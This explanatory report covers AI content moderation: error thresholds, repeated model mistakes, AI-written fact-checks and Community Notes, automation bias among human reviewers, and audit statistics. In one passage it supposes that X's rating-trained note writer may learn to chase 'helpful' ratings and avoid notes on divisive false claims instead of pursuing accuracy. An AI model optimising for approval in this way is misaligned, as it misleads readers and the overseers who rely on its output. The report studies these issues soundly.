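| Add a reader notice | Readers doubt a true post and its author | 3 times as bad | 0.75 |
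| Remove the post | Nobody can read it | 9 times as bad | 0.90 |
| Ban the account | The author loses old posts, contacts and the chance to reply | 99 times as bad | 0.99 |

Under these thresholds, a post with a 0.8 probability of violating the rule would rank lower and carry a notice, but it would stay up.

The harm a mistake does also depends on what the platform does to the post and when. A notice that calls a post false can damage its author's reputation. A notice that only links to the election office's list of polling stations does little harm even on a correct post, so a platform could reasonably show it when the probability that the post is false is only 0.1. On the night before an election, missing a false polling address is worse than usual, but so is removing a correct one, because the author can't get it restored before people vote.

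*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X in which 1,256 American users, recruited in the summer of 2024, installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. GPT-3.5 checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence. For one group, the extension moved posts with at least four of these attitudes further down the feed for a week. This reordering alone cut the number of such posts that people saw by 91%.

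These people ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of the hostile posts became 2.5 degrees cooler. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in American polarisation. The first effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 degrees. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether either effect would last.

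"We didn't remove anything," researcher Chenyan Jia told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*, citing concerns about censorship. Readers could still find every post by scrolling far enough, so a wrong label did them very little harm. The base-rate problem also affected the rule less, because GPT-3.5 put about 11% of the posts in people's feeds in the hostile category. If that is roughly correct, the model from the main example would have a precision of 68% instead of 15%.

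The experiment is much weaker evidence that ranking is harmless to authors. It changed the feeds of a few hundred people, so the people who wrote the hostile posts lost hardly any readers. If X applied the same rule to everyone, those writers could lose most of their audience, which would be close to having their posts removed. They might never find out, since 74% of participants didn't notice any effect on their experience of X, and an author can see even less of what changed. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore easier to defend for moving a post down a few places than for moving it so far down that few people see it.

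Account bans are at the other extreme. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who lose Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake can often appeal only to AI. A mistake does more harm when the platform won't correct it, so a platform with a poor appeals process should set a higher threshold for bans.

### When one mistake repeats

Banning an account only after several violations gives little protection when the model repeats the same mistake, because the flags are not independent evidence. Suppose a platform bans anyone with three flagged posts in a year, and its model wrongly flags one acceptable post in a thousand. If the errors are scattered at random, someone who writes 300 acceptable posts a year has about a 0.4% chance of a ban. But if the model consistently flags a harmless phrase that this person uses in every tenth post, it will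 flag 30 posts and the ban is certain.

A whole campaign can suffer like the users of the misread slang phrase described earlier. Suppose 20,000 people on the east side post the slogan "Bury the mayor on Tuesday", meaning at the ballot box. Human reviewers who misread it as a threat 5% of the time would remove 1,000 posts, while a model that always misreads it would remove all 20,000. Removing every post is much more than twenty times as bad as removing 5% of them, because the remaining 95% can still carry the message. The cost formula doesn't capture this difference because it weights every wrongful removal equally, so it would rate the two systems as equally bad if they made the same total number of mistakes across the platform.

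A Meta employee told the Guardian that automated systems work faster than people, so their mistakes can happen at a greater scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). Meta's own *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) offers some evidence of this, reporting that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" at the end of 2025.

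Repeated errors are also more likely to hurt one side. Random mistakes tend to even out between two large groups of supporters, but a repeated mistake about a slogan or a candidate's name keeps affecting the same side. According to Wallace, Lula's campaign complained during the Brazilian election that Meta's automatic translation had turned comments calling Flávio Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into ones calling him a "future president". Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that Meta's errors varied by candidate, and that this undermined its explanation that they were technical. That argument is weaker than it seems. An unintentional technical error could easily favour one candidate every time it occurred, and it could do as much damage as a deliberate one.

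Overall precision is a poor way to detect such an error. If a platform that removes a million posts a day with 91% precision also wrongly removed the 20,000 slogan posts, its precision would fall to about 89%. In a random sample of 1,000 removals, that drop is about the size of the margin of error. The sample would contain around 20 copies of the slogan, but a reviewer who made the same mistake as the model would mark their removal as correct.

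A platform would be more likely to catch the mistake if it grouped flagged posts with similar wording and had someone who knows the local politics check a few from each large group before the system acted on the rest. Meta told Brazil's electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' ad accounts within two hours. That review protects the candidates, but it would not help 20,000 residents posting the same slogan.

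## How do readers respond to fact-checks written by AI?

A fact-check helps readers if it makes them more likely to believe true posts and less likely to believe false ones. Researchers combine the two in a measure called discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. In most experiments, readers move towards the AI system's verdict, so they often adopt its mistakes.

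### Wrong and unsure verdicts

An early experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which could not search the web. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people saw only the headlines. Others saw a fact-check by ChatGPT under each one, could click to reveal it, or saw fact-checks that people had written. These were ChatGPT's verdicts:

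| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

The model caught 90% of the false headlines but confirmed only 15% of the true ones. People who had to see its fact-checks scored 4.5 points lower on discernment than people who saw none, although the difference could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

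The harm is clearer in the cases where ChatGPT failed. When it called a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline fell by about 13 percentage points. When it was unsure about a false headline, the share rose by 9 points. Its unsure answers often said that something was possible but that it had no information about whether it had happened, and some readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. They may also have assumed that ChatGPT, which called so many headlines false, would have called this one false if it were. That would have been a reasonable guess, since 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. Because only two were false, the result may also partly reflect those particular stories.

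Most of the advantage of human fact-checks came from greater belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT rarely gave a clear answer about those, so the comparison doesn't show that people distrust AI. To isolate the effect of the author, the researchers would have had to show readers the same verdicts, attributed either to a person or to a machine.

People who chose to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones it had correctly labeled false. But they picked which headlines to check, and they may have picked those they already found believable.

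### Newer chatbots, with a political slant

Current models confirm true headlines far more often than earlier ones did. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two chatbots built from GPT-5.1 with web search. One was instructed to reflect a left-leaning ideology and could search only left-leaning news outlets, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Both also had to cite fact-checking sites where possible. They correctly labelled between 80% and 91% of the true headlines and between 85% and 91% of the false ones.

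In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second they chose one. The table shows the average change in trust:

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
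| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a headline was true, a wrong verdict from the chatbot changed people's trust in it about as much as a correct one. People were harder to persuade when the chatbot called a false headline true, but their trust in it still rose. A verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, whereas ChatGPT's unsure answers had raised belief in them. But in the first experiment, this verdict lowered trust in true headlines even more than in false ones. A platform therefore can't assume that readers will treat "unverifiable" as neutral.

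The chatbots' politics made little difference overall. In the first experiment by He and colleagues, chatbots were less effective at raising trust in true headlines when both the chatbot and the headline seemed distant from the reader's politics. A conservative might resist a liberal chatbot that confirms good news for Democrats. There was no such pattern for false headlines. When people could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one, which was slightly less accurate.

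Each participant rated the same headline before and after talking to the chatbot, so some may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it. The shifts could be smaller for someone who glances at a notice while scrolling.

A chatbot's well-known name can affect readers' reactions more than a slant in what it writes. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when the researchers disclosed which model had written the fact-checks, reactions to Grok, though not to Perplexity, split along party lines. The two chatbots in the slant experiments had no public reputation.

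AI disclosure labels can make people doubt a post. A survey experiment on British adults, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), found this effect on written text. The labels may also make people doubt a fact-check.

### Warning readers in advance

Platforms and election offices can also warn people about a false claim before they encounter it, which researchers call prebunking. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, tested AI-written warnings on 4,293 registered American voters before the 2024 election. The researchers assigned each voter one of five election myths, such as the claim that hackers change results. Half read an AI-written rebuttal of the myth, and the other half read an AI-written article about returning to the office. Everyone then read a persuasive human-written article promoting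 the myth.

On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the myth rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had read about offices. Among those who had read the warning, it fell from 4.85 to 4.78. The warning hardly reduced existing belief, but it stopped the persuasive article from increasing it. The effect was similar for both parties and was still detectable a week later, though smaller.

Confidence in the national vote count fell by 0.17 points among people who saw the warning and by 0.37 points among those who didn't. A week later, Linegar and colleagues could no longer detect a difference between the two groups. Warning people about one rumour evidently does less to protect their trust in elections as a whole than to reduce their belief in that rumour.

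The researchers also found no detectable difference between articles that people had helped to write and articles that came straight from the model. That is encouraging for speed, but people had still done much of the work by revising the prompt repeatedly until its output needed no edits. The prompt also included the American cybersecurity agency's guidance on election security. The experiment showed people the warning before the rumour, which a platform can do only for rumours it anticipates.

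### How Community Notes chooses what to show

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found a 46% drop in reposts after X attached a note to a misleading post. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes, so they have an interest in its success, but others did the research they cite.

X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025. People still rate every note, and an algorithm uses their ratings to decide which notes the public sees. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula with which it predicts a person's rating of a note:

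predicted rating = μ + i_rater + i_note + (f_rater × f_note)

- **μ** is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- **i_rater** is how generous this particular rater is.
- **f_rater** and **f_note** stand for viewpoints. Their product is positive if the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative if they lean in opposite directions.
- **i_note** is the helpfulness that remains after the formula has accounted for generosity and shared viewpoints. X shows the note if this number passes a threshold.

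The software looks for the values that best fit all the ratings at once. It infers raters' viewpoints from which notes they like and dislike rather than from questions about their politics.

Suppose two notes are proposed for the post about nine closed polling stations, and 1,000 people rate each one, 900 of them left-leaning. For simplicity, let μ and i_rater add up to 0.2 for everyone, let f_rater be −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters, and let the threshold be 0.4. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0.

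Everyone on the left finds the first note helpful and nobody on the right does. The values f_note = −0.5 and i_note = 0.3 fit these ratings, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 on the right. X keeps the first note hidden, although 90% of raters found it helpful. The second note is helpful to 80% of raters on each side, so f_note is 0 and i_note is 0.6. X shows it, even though it would have lost to the first note in a simple vote.

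The real algorithm also penalises large values, five times as heavily for i_note as for the viewpoint terms, so it attributes ratings to shared viewpoint where possible. A note with few ratings also gets a low score, because there is too little evidence to outweigh the penalty. According to Miller and colleagues, a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to appear.

X displayed only 10% of the 437,396 notes in the data that Chuai and colleagues examined, which end in mid-2024. Almost a third of the displayed notes later disappeared, and notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to do so. Once a note was public, it received many ratings. People who shared its author's viewpoint became more supportive and people with opposing views became more negative, so displaying a note can undo the agreement that led X to display it.

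### A field test of AI-written notes

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. X supplied posts that enough users had flagged as possibly misleading. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether each post needed a note. It rejected 29% of the posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 7% for lack of evidence. It wrote notes on the rest, and software checked the links, the length and whether the wording was too opinionated. Raters could see that AI had written the notes.

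The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. They counted "somewhat helpful" as half a point and grouped raters by the algorithm's viewpoint scores, which closely follow political leaning.

Raters in the centre scored AI notes about 10 points higher out of 100 than human notes. The advantage was about the same on the left, but only around 1 point on the right. Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes get better ratings across the political spectrum. This somewhat overstates the result on the right, and their fitted curve shows human notes scoring higher among the most right-leaning raters.

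Despite the better ratings, fewer AI notes reached the public:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the public | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Li and Bakker attribute the lower display rate to timing. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, while the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Later notes collect fewer ratings, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

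To test this explanation, the researchers recalculated the scores using only raters who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored 0.21 and human notes 0.18. With so few ratings left, only 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes would have passed the threshold, a difference that could be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 16% of the time and the human note 13%.

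Timing therefore probably explains much of the gap in display rates. The small advantage on the right may explain some of it too, because the algorithm rewards notes that appeal to both sides.

Raters could also tick reasons for their ratings. They were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources (58% versus 51%) and less likely to criticise them as argumentative or biased (15% versus 22%). The AI writer cited Reuters far more often than people did, while people more often cited other posts on X. But in 37% of the critical ratings of AI notes, raters said the post didn't need a note, compared with 26% for human notes. This often happened when the model treated a joke or a personal opinion as a factual claim. For example, a note correcting the bitter joke about voting on Wednesday may be accurate and still annoy readers.

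### "Helpful" does not mean "accurate"

The field test measured raters' opinions of the notes, not their accuracy. Critical raters ticked the "incorrect" box about equally often for AI notes (24%) and human notes (23%). The AI writer's advantage was in its sources and tone.

Raters can quickly recognise a rude note or a missing link, but checking a claim takes time that many volunteers won't spend. Raters on both sides can agree on a wrong note if they share a misconception, or if its source looks respectable but doesn't support it. They can also reject a correct note because it embarrasses a politician they like. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers have long cautioned that the system works best on subjects where there is already broad consensus. COVID-19 vaccines are one such subject, and Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on them entirely accurate.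 We can't assume the same accuracy for notes on disputes such as those about a mayor's motives.

The difference between a helpful note and an accurate one matters more when a model learns from the ratings. Miller and colleagues describe X's own AI system, the Community Writer. One of its models writes notes, and learned to do so from data on what people had found helpful. Another predicts whether a draft will earn "helpful" status, and a third deletes published notes that seem unlikely to earn it, sometimes after only three ratings. Such a system learns to be accurate only to the extent that raters notice errors. It may also learn to avoid writing notes about divisive false claims, because those notes are unlikely to be rated helpful.

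By its own measure, the Community Writer works very well. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed while using 22% of all ratings. Columbia Journalism Review reported that in the first months after X admitted AI writers, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of visible notes. The AI share reached about 18% in early January 2026, and by May eight AI contributors wrote just over half, according to Indicator, which raised the concern that a project meant to broaden participation now depends on very few operators. Raters still decide which notes appear, but they can choose only among proposed notes, and X's own system now proposes about four in ten of those.

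AI may also be driving volunteers away. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who compared activity in Community Notes after Grok launched on X with the trend beforehand. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that trend within three months, though other changes on X could have contributed. Community Notes needs enough people with differing views to rate its notes, and AI that writes notes faster can't replace those raters.

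X is also testing notes that people and AI write together. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a cycle in which AI drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and AI revises it. The cycle ends when the note reaches a stable "helpful" status or after two weeks, which could be too late for a post about an election.

### When notices only ever say "false"

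Contributors to Community Notes can write that a post is not misleading, but X does not show those notes to the public, however well people rate them. X stopped giving them "helpful" status in 2022, after finding that raters often thought the posts needed no note, though it says it plans to allow it again. Wack and Warren found 2,981 of these notes in their sample of posts that users had asked Grok to check. About 61% of the ratings on them were "helpful", compared with 50% for notes that called a post misleading.

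Readers seem to want confirmation, since Grok rated 51.4% of these posts true when it gave a clear verdict. That figure excludes the fifth of answered posts that received a mixed verdict, and it depends on Grok's judgement. If it is roughly right, a system that can only label posts false cannot help about half the people who ask.

Such a system can also mislead people about the posts it leaves alone. Wack and Warren cite a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, though not every experiment has found it.

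On X, the absence of a note is little reason to trust a post. Only 3.3% of all posts in the sample displayed a note, and notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts are correct, 48.6% of the posts with a clear verdict were false, as were 47.2% of those without a note. By the same verdicts, about 81% of the posts with a note were false, so the presence of a note is much more informative.

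Warnings can also make people doubt true posts. Wack and Warren cite experiments in which fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) found no such side effect when they taught some of 749 American adults about common persuasion strategies. One group also read a reminder that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false. Belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, at 5.08 or 5.09 on a seven-point scale. The lesson with the reminder improved people's judgement of unfamiliar claims, but the average gain across all claims was too small to distinguish from chance.

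The reminder mattered more when Guo and colleagues gave the same lesson to a language model. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Flash became more doubtful of true claims but not of false ones, while with it, the model judged both better. A platform that tells a model to look for manipulative techniques should probably include a similar sentence in its prompt.

Showing notes that confirm true posts would meet some of the demand, but mistaken confirmations could mislead readers. In the slant experiments, trust in a false headline rose when the chatbots called it true. Grok already confirms posts, often without giving readers a way to check its answer. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of its answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

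A one-word verdict also works poorly for posts that are accurate but incomplete. Suppose a post says the mayor closed nine polling stations but omits that eleven larger ones opened nearby. Rating it "false" would be wrong because the number is correct, but rating it "true" would reinforce a misleading impression. A notice that gives both numbers and links to the city's list avoids the problem. Readers may also trust such a notice more. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted notes that explained what was wrong with a particular post more than generic warnings.

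## What must human reviewers do?

Few platforms could afford to have people check everything a model flags. In the example with 100 million posts a day, the model flags 5.85 million. If each person reviews 500 posts a day, which allows just under a minute per post, checking them all takes 11,700 people. About 85% of the posts they read are acceptable. Raising the model's specificity from 95% to 99.9% would cut the flags to 999,000 and the reviewers to about 2,000, but most platforms would still have to choose which flagged posts people review.

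### Four jobs

People can decide individual cases, hear appeals, check random samples and write the policy. A company that gives them only one of these jobs can still say that it has human oversight, but each job finds mistakes that the others miss:

| Job | What people look at | What they can't find this way |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding cases | Posts on which the model is unsure or a mistake would be costly | Confident mistakes on ordinary posts |
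| Hearing appeals | Decisions that an author disputes | Missed violations, and wrongful decisions that nobody disputes |
| Checking random samples | Posts picked by chance, whatever the model decided | Most individual mistakes, because the sample is small |
| Writing and revising the policy | The rule and the cases it handles badly | Mistakes in applying a good rule |

Appeals are a poor substitute for the other jobs. If one wronged author in fifty appeals, even perfect reviewers will correct only 2% of the wrongful decisions. The share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure the moderation error rate, because the authors who appeal are probably those with the strongest cases or the most to lose. A successful appeal is much more useful if the platform then looks for other posts with the same wording. One appeal over "Bury the mayor on Tuesday" could restore all 20,000 copies. Whatever the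 law requires, the appeal should go to someone who had no part in the original decision.

Someone also has to decide whether a rule against misleading posts should cover the post about nine closed polling stations when eleven larger ones have opened, and write that decision down. Reviewing more cases can't settle the question. Neumann and colleagues argue that people must keep this job because AI "can only look backward", while a policy has to reflect what a community values now. A model can still help by applying a draft rule to last month's posts and listing the labels that would change. People then judge whether those changes are improvements.

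### Why the model's doubts are a poor guide

Many systems send people the posts that the model labels with the least confidence. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at TikTok. For the simpler rules, TikTok accepts the model's label if the score is very high or very low, and a person judges the videos in between. If that person disagrees with the model, a second person breaks the tie. The team avoided using a second model to break ties because it usually gives the same answer as the first.

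The team looked for thresholds that let the model label as many videos as possible while keeping overall quality at least as high as people achieved alone. These thresholds cut human work by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for improper promotion. None of these rules concerns politics, and the wide range suggests that a platform would have to measure the reduction separately for each rule. Matching human quality can also be a modest standard, since the human labels for suggestive videos had an F1 of only 0.73.

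This method's weakness is that nobody reviews the posts the model is confident about. If the model is confident that the photograph of the padlocked polling station dates from election day, the post never reaches a reviewer. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but doesn't change which posts enter it. Retraining may not help either, because if all the new human labels come from posts in the uncertain range, they will include no examples of the model's confident mistakes.

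These mistakes can outnumber the ones people see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a model with web search on 1,918 sentences written by the chatbot Gemini, and reported the results in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The model judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence score was the share of runs that gave the most common answer. It was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while a majority vote among people was right about 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right about 71.3% and the model about 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

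The model made about 236 mistakes, roughly 125 of them on sentences it did not pass to human reviewers. Even perfect reviewers could therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Sending reviewers every sentence would have made the results worse, because people were less accurate than the model on those sentences. To catch the model's confident mistakes, reviewers need to check a random sample carefully instead. TikTok does some of this by checking a sample of the labels it accepts from a model, at the same rate as it checks human labels.

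A platform can also choose which posts to review by how many people are likely to see them. Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers who started with the tweets that had both a high hate score and a lot of early engagement. Three people reviewed each tweet, at 100 reviews an hour. With the staff Twitter reported, the reviewers would have prevented about a quarter of the engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The simulation assumes reviewers act soon after a tweet appears, which is harder when they have to research a political claim first.

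### When reviewers see the label first

Sending a post to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer judges it independently. Several recent experiments on work like moderation have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Without help, a majority of annotators chose only 40% of the tags GPT-4 had chosen. When other annotators saw GPT-4's tags as suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%. The suggestions didn't save time, but people felt more confident in their answers.

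The task was subjective, so some of GPT-4's tags may have been reasonable ones that people hadn't thought of. But labels from people who have seen a model's suggestions are a poor test of that model. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 when measured against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. A platform that asks reviewers to approve its model's labels, and then uses the approved labels as the reference, will think the model is much better than it is.

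In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures from company reports. They were told that an AI had extracted the figures, and the researchers had planted errors in them. People caught 82% of the misspelt numbers but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the task's rules to recognise. A moderator might similarly notice a wrong election date but overlook an exception for satire.

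Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half did. A moderation tool that requires a written reason for overruling the model, but not for agreeing with it, could likewise lead reviewers to overrule it less often. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

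Professional moderators may be less easily swayed than the people in both experiments, who were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did a task from their own job. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found in an experiment that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, though this could also mean ignoring good advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A moderator with a minute per post and a daily target has little time to use their expertise, so a platform would need to measure the bias among its own staff.

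### Which remedies work?

Reviewers could decide before they see the model's label, but evidence that this reduces automation bias is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites research in which this kind of delay reduced the bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three such methods failed. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found that such methods make the bias worse.

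The case for having reviewers judge before they see the model's label is much stronger for audits, because the label can't influence a judgement they have already recorded. The platform should therefore keep that first judgement as the reference label, even if the reviewer later changes it.

Reviewers can take longer when they work without the model's label. In a very small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators working without labels needed about 50% more time and agreed slightly less often. The team went back to showing them the labels. That may have been sensible for the team's purpose, but the labels could have raised agreement by influencing both annotators. In an audit of several hundred posts, working without labels would add about a day's work.

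Reviewers who decide live cases might do better if they see the model's evidence but not its verdict. Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of help on sentences that were difficult for the model. Showing people only its search results and quotations from web pages raised their average accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy rose when the model's hidden verdict was right and did not detectably fall when it was wrong. When people also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they did better on the sentences it had labelled correctly but worse on the others.

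In a later round, when the participants had more practice, the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. The fullest version, which included the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. A platform would therefore have to repeat such tests as its reviewers gain experience.

Another option is to show reviewers arguments for several answers. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts on an imitation social network and choose the law each post broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, and another saw arguments for and against several laws. When the researchers made the AI favour the wrong law, 46% of the first group and 74% of the second chose the right one. When the AI was right, the groups scored 87% and 82%, a difference that could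 be due to chance, and the second group took about half a minute longer.

Seeing arguments did not lead people to choose milder actions. When the AI favoured a law that was too broad, 92% of those who saw arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could also be chance. A reviewer can evidently pick the right rule and still choose too harsh a penalty, so a platform should ask about the two separately.

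For the polling post, these results favour showing reviewers the post, the rule and the city's list of polling stations, but not the model's label, "false, 0.93". The platform could check that reviewers are paying attention by adding posts with known answers. Tonneau and colleagues put four in every batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the batch if an annotator missed any. If reviewers see the model's labels, the platform could measure automation bias directly by including a few that are deliberately wrong.

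### How many posts to check

A random sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose a platform thinks that about 90% of its flags are correct and wants to know the precision to within 2 percentage points. The number of flagged posts it needs is

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 864

The 1.96 means the margin will hold for about 95% of such samples. The required sample size is practically the same whether the platform flags a million posts a day or a hundred million. One person could check 864 posts in two days, and three people judging every post independently would need about five working days between them.

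This gives only the average precision across all flags. A platform that wants the same margin for each of 20 languages needs about 17,000 posts in total. Political posts also need their own sample, but a rougher estimate may be enough at first. If their precision is about 60%, a sample of 369 posts is enough to measure it to within 5 points. Reviewers who see only flagged posts can guess the model's label, so the platform should mix in posts that the model did not flag.

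Missed violations are much harder to find. In the main example, 100,000 of the 94.15 million posts that the model leaves unflagged are violations, or about one in 1,000. A random sample of 864 unflagged posts would contain about one violation. Finding 100 would take roughly 94,000 reviews, or 188 days of one person's work.

The reviewers' own mistakes would also outnumber the real violations they find. If they wrongly call 1% of acceptable posts violations, those 94,000 reviews will produce about 940 false discoveries along with the 100 real ones, so someone has to check every apparent miss again. Tonneau and colleagues rechecked each tweet that any of their three annotators had called hateful.

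Reviewers can find missed violations much faster by sampling more heavily from posts with higher scores. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, about half the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. If half the missed posts in the example are similarly among the top 3% of the unflagged ones, about one in 56 posts in that group is a violation, and finding 100 takes about 5,600 reviews.

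The platform can't ignore the other 97%, because the model's most confident misses are there. In another 5,600 reviews from that group, reviewers would find about three violations, each representing some 16,000 others. If they happened to find one or six instead, the estimate for the group would be about 16,000 or 98,000 rather than 50,000. High-scoring samples are therefore good for finding examples to learn from, but even a large audit gives only a rough count of what the model misses.

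### Estimating how common violations are

Platforms also want to know the base rate. The share of posts that the model flags is a bad estimate of it, since in the example 5.85% are flagged and only 1% are violations. This flag rate is the denominator of the earlier formula for precision:

flag rate = recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

Rearranging this gives a correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

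base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Recall and specificity come from posts that people have labelled. With the right values, the formula gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 ÷ 0.85, which is 1%.

A small error in the estimate of specificity can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If the audit puts specificity at 96% when it is really 95%, the formula returns 2.15%, more than twice the true rate. An estimate of 94% gives −0.18%, which is impossible. The effect is this large because one percentage point of specificity represents 990,000 acceptable posts a day, about as many as all the real violations. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports the same problem in a test of film recommendations. Its estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

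*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the model is barely better than guessing. If recall is 30% and specificity is 75%, the correction divides by 0.05, which multiplies any error in the flag rate by 20.

A very low flag rate does not by itself show that false claims are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested a model that checks the work of AI agents, concludes that a flag rate of zero from a model with low recall gives no information about the true rate. If a platform's model flags no false claims in a language with few speakers, users may be posting very few, or the model may not work in that language. Only people who read the language can determine which explanation is correct.

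In the example, it would be easier to count violations directly. By labeling about 9,500 randomly chosen posts, people can estimate a 1% base rate to within 0.2 percentage points. To reach that margin with the correction, they would have to label over 60,000 acceptable posts just to measure the specificity precisely enough. The correction is therefore most useful when a platform can reuse a large stock of existing labels. It can reuse them only while the model's error rates stay the same, which is a risky assumption in election week.

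Newer methods combine the two approaches. One of them is prediction-powered inference, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a version called PPI++. People label a small random sample, and the model labels both that sample and a much larger set of posts:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (model's flag rate overall − model's flag rate in the sample)

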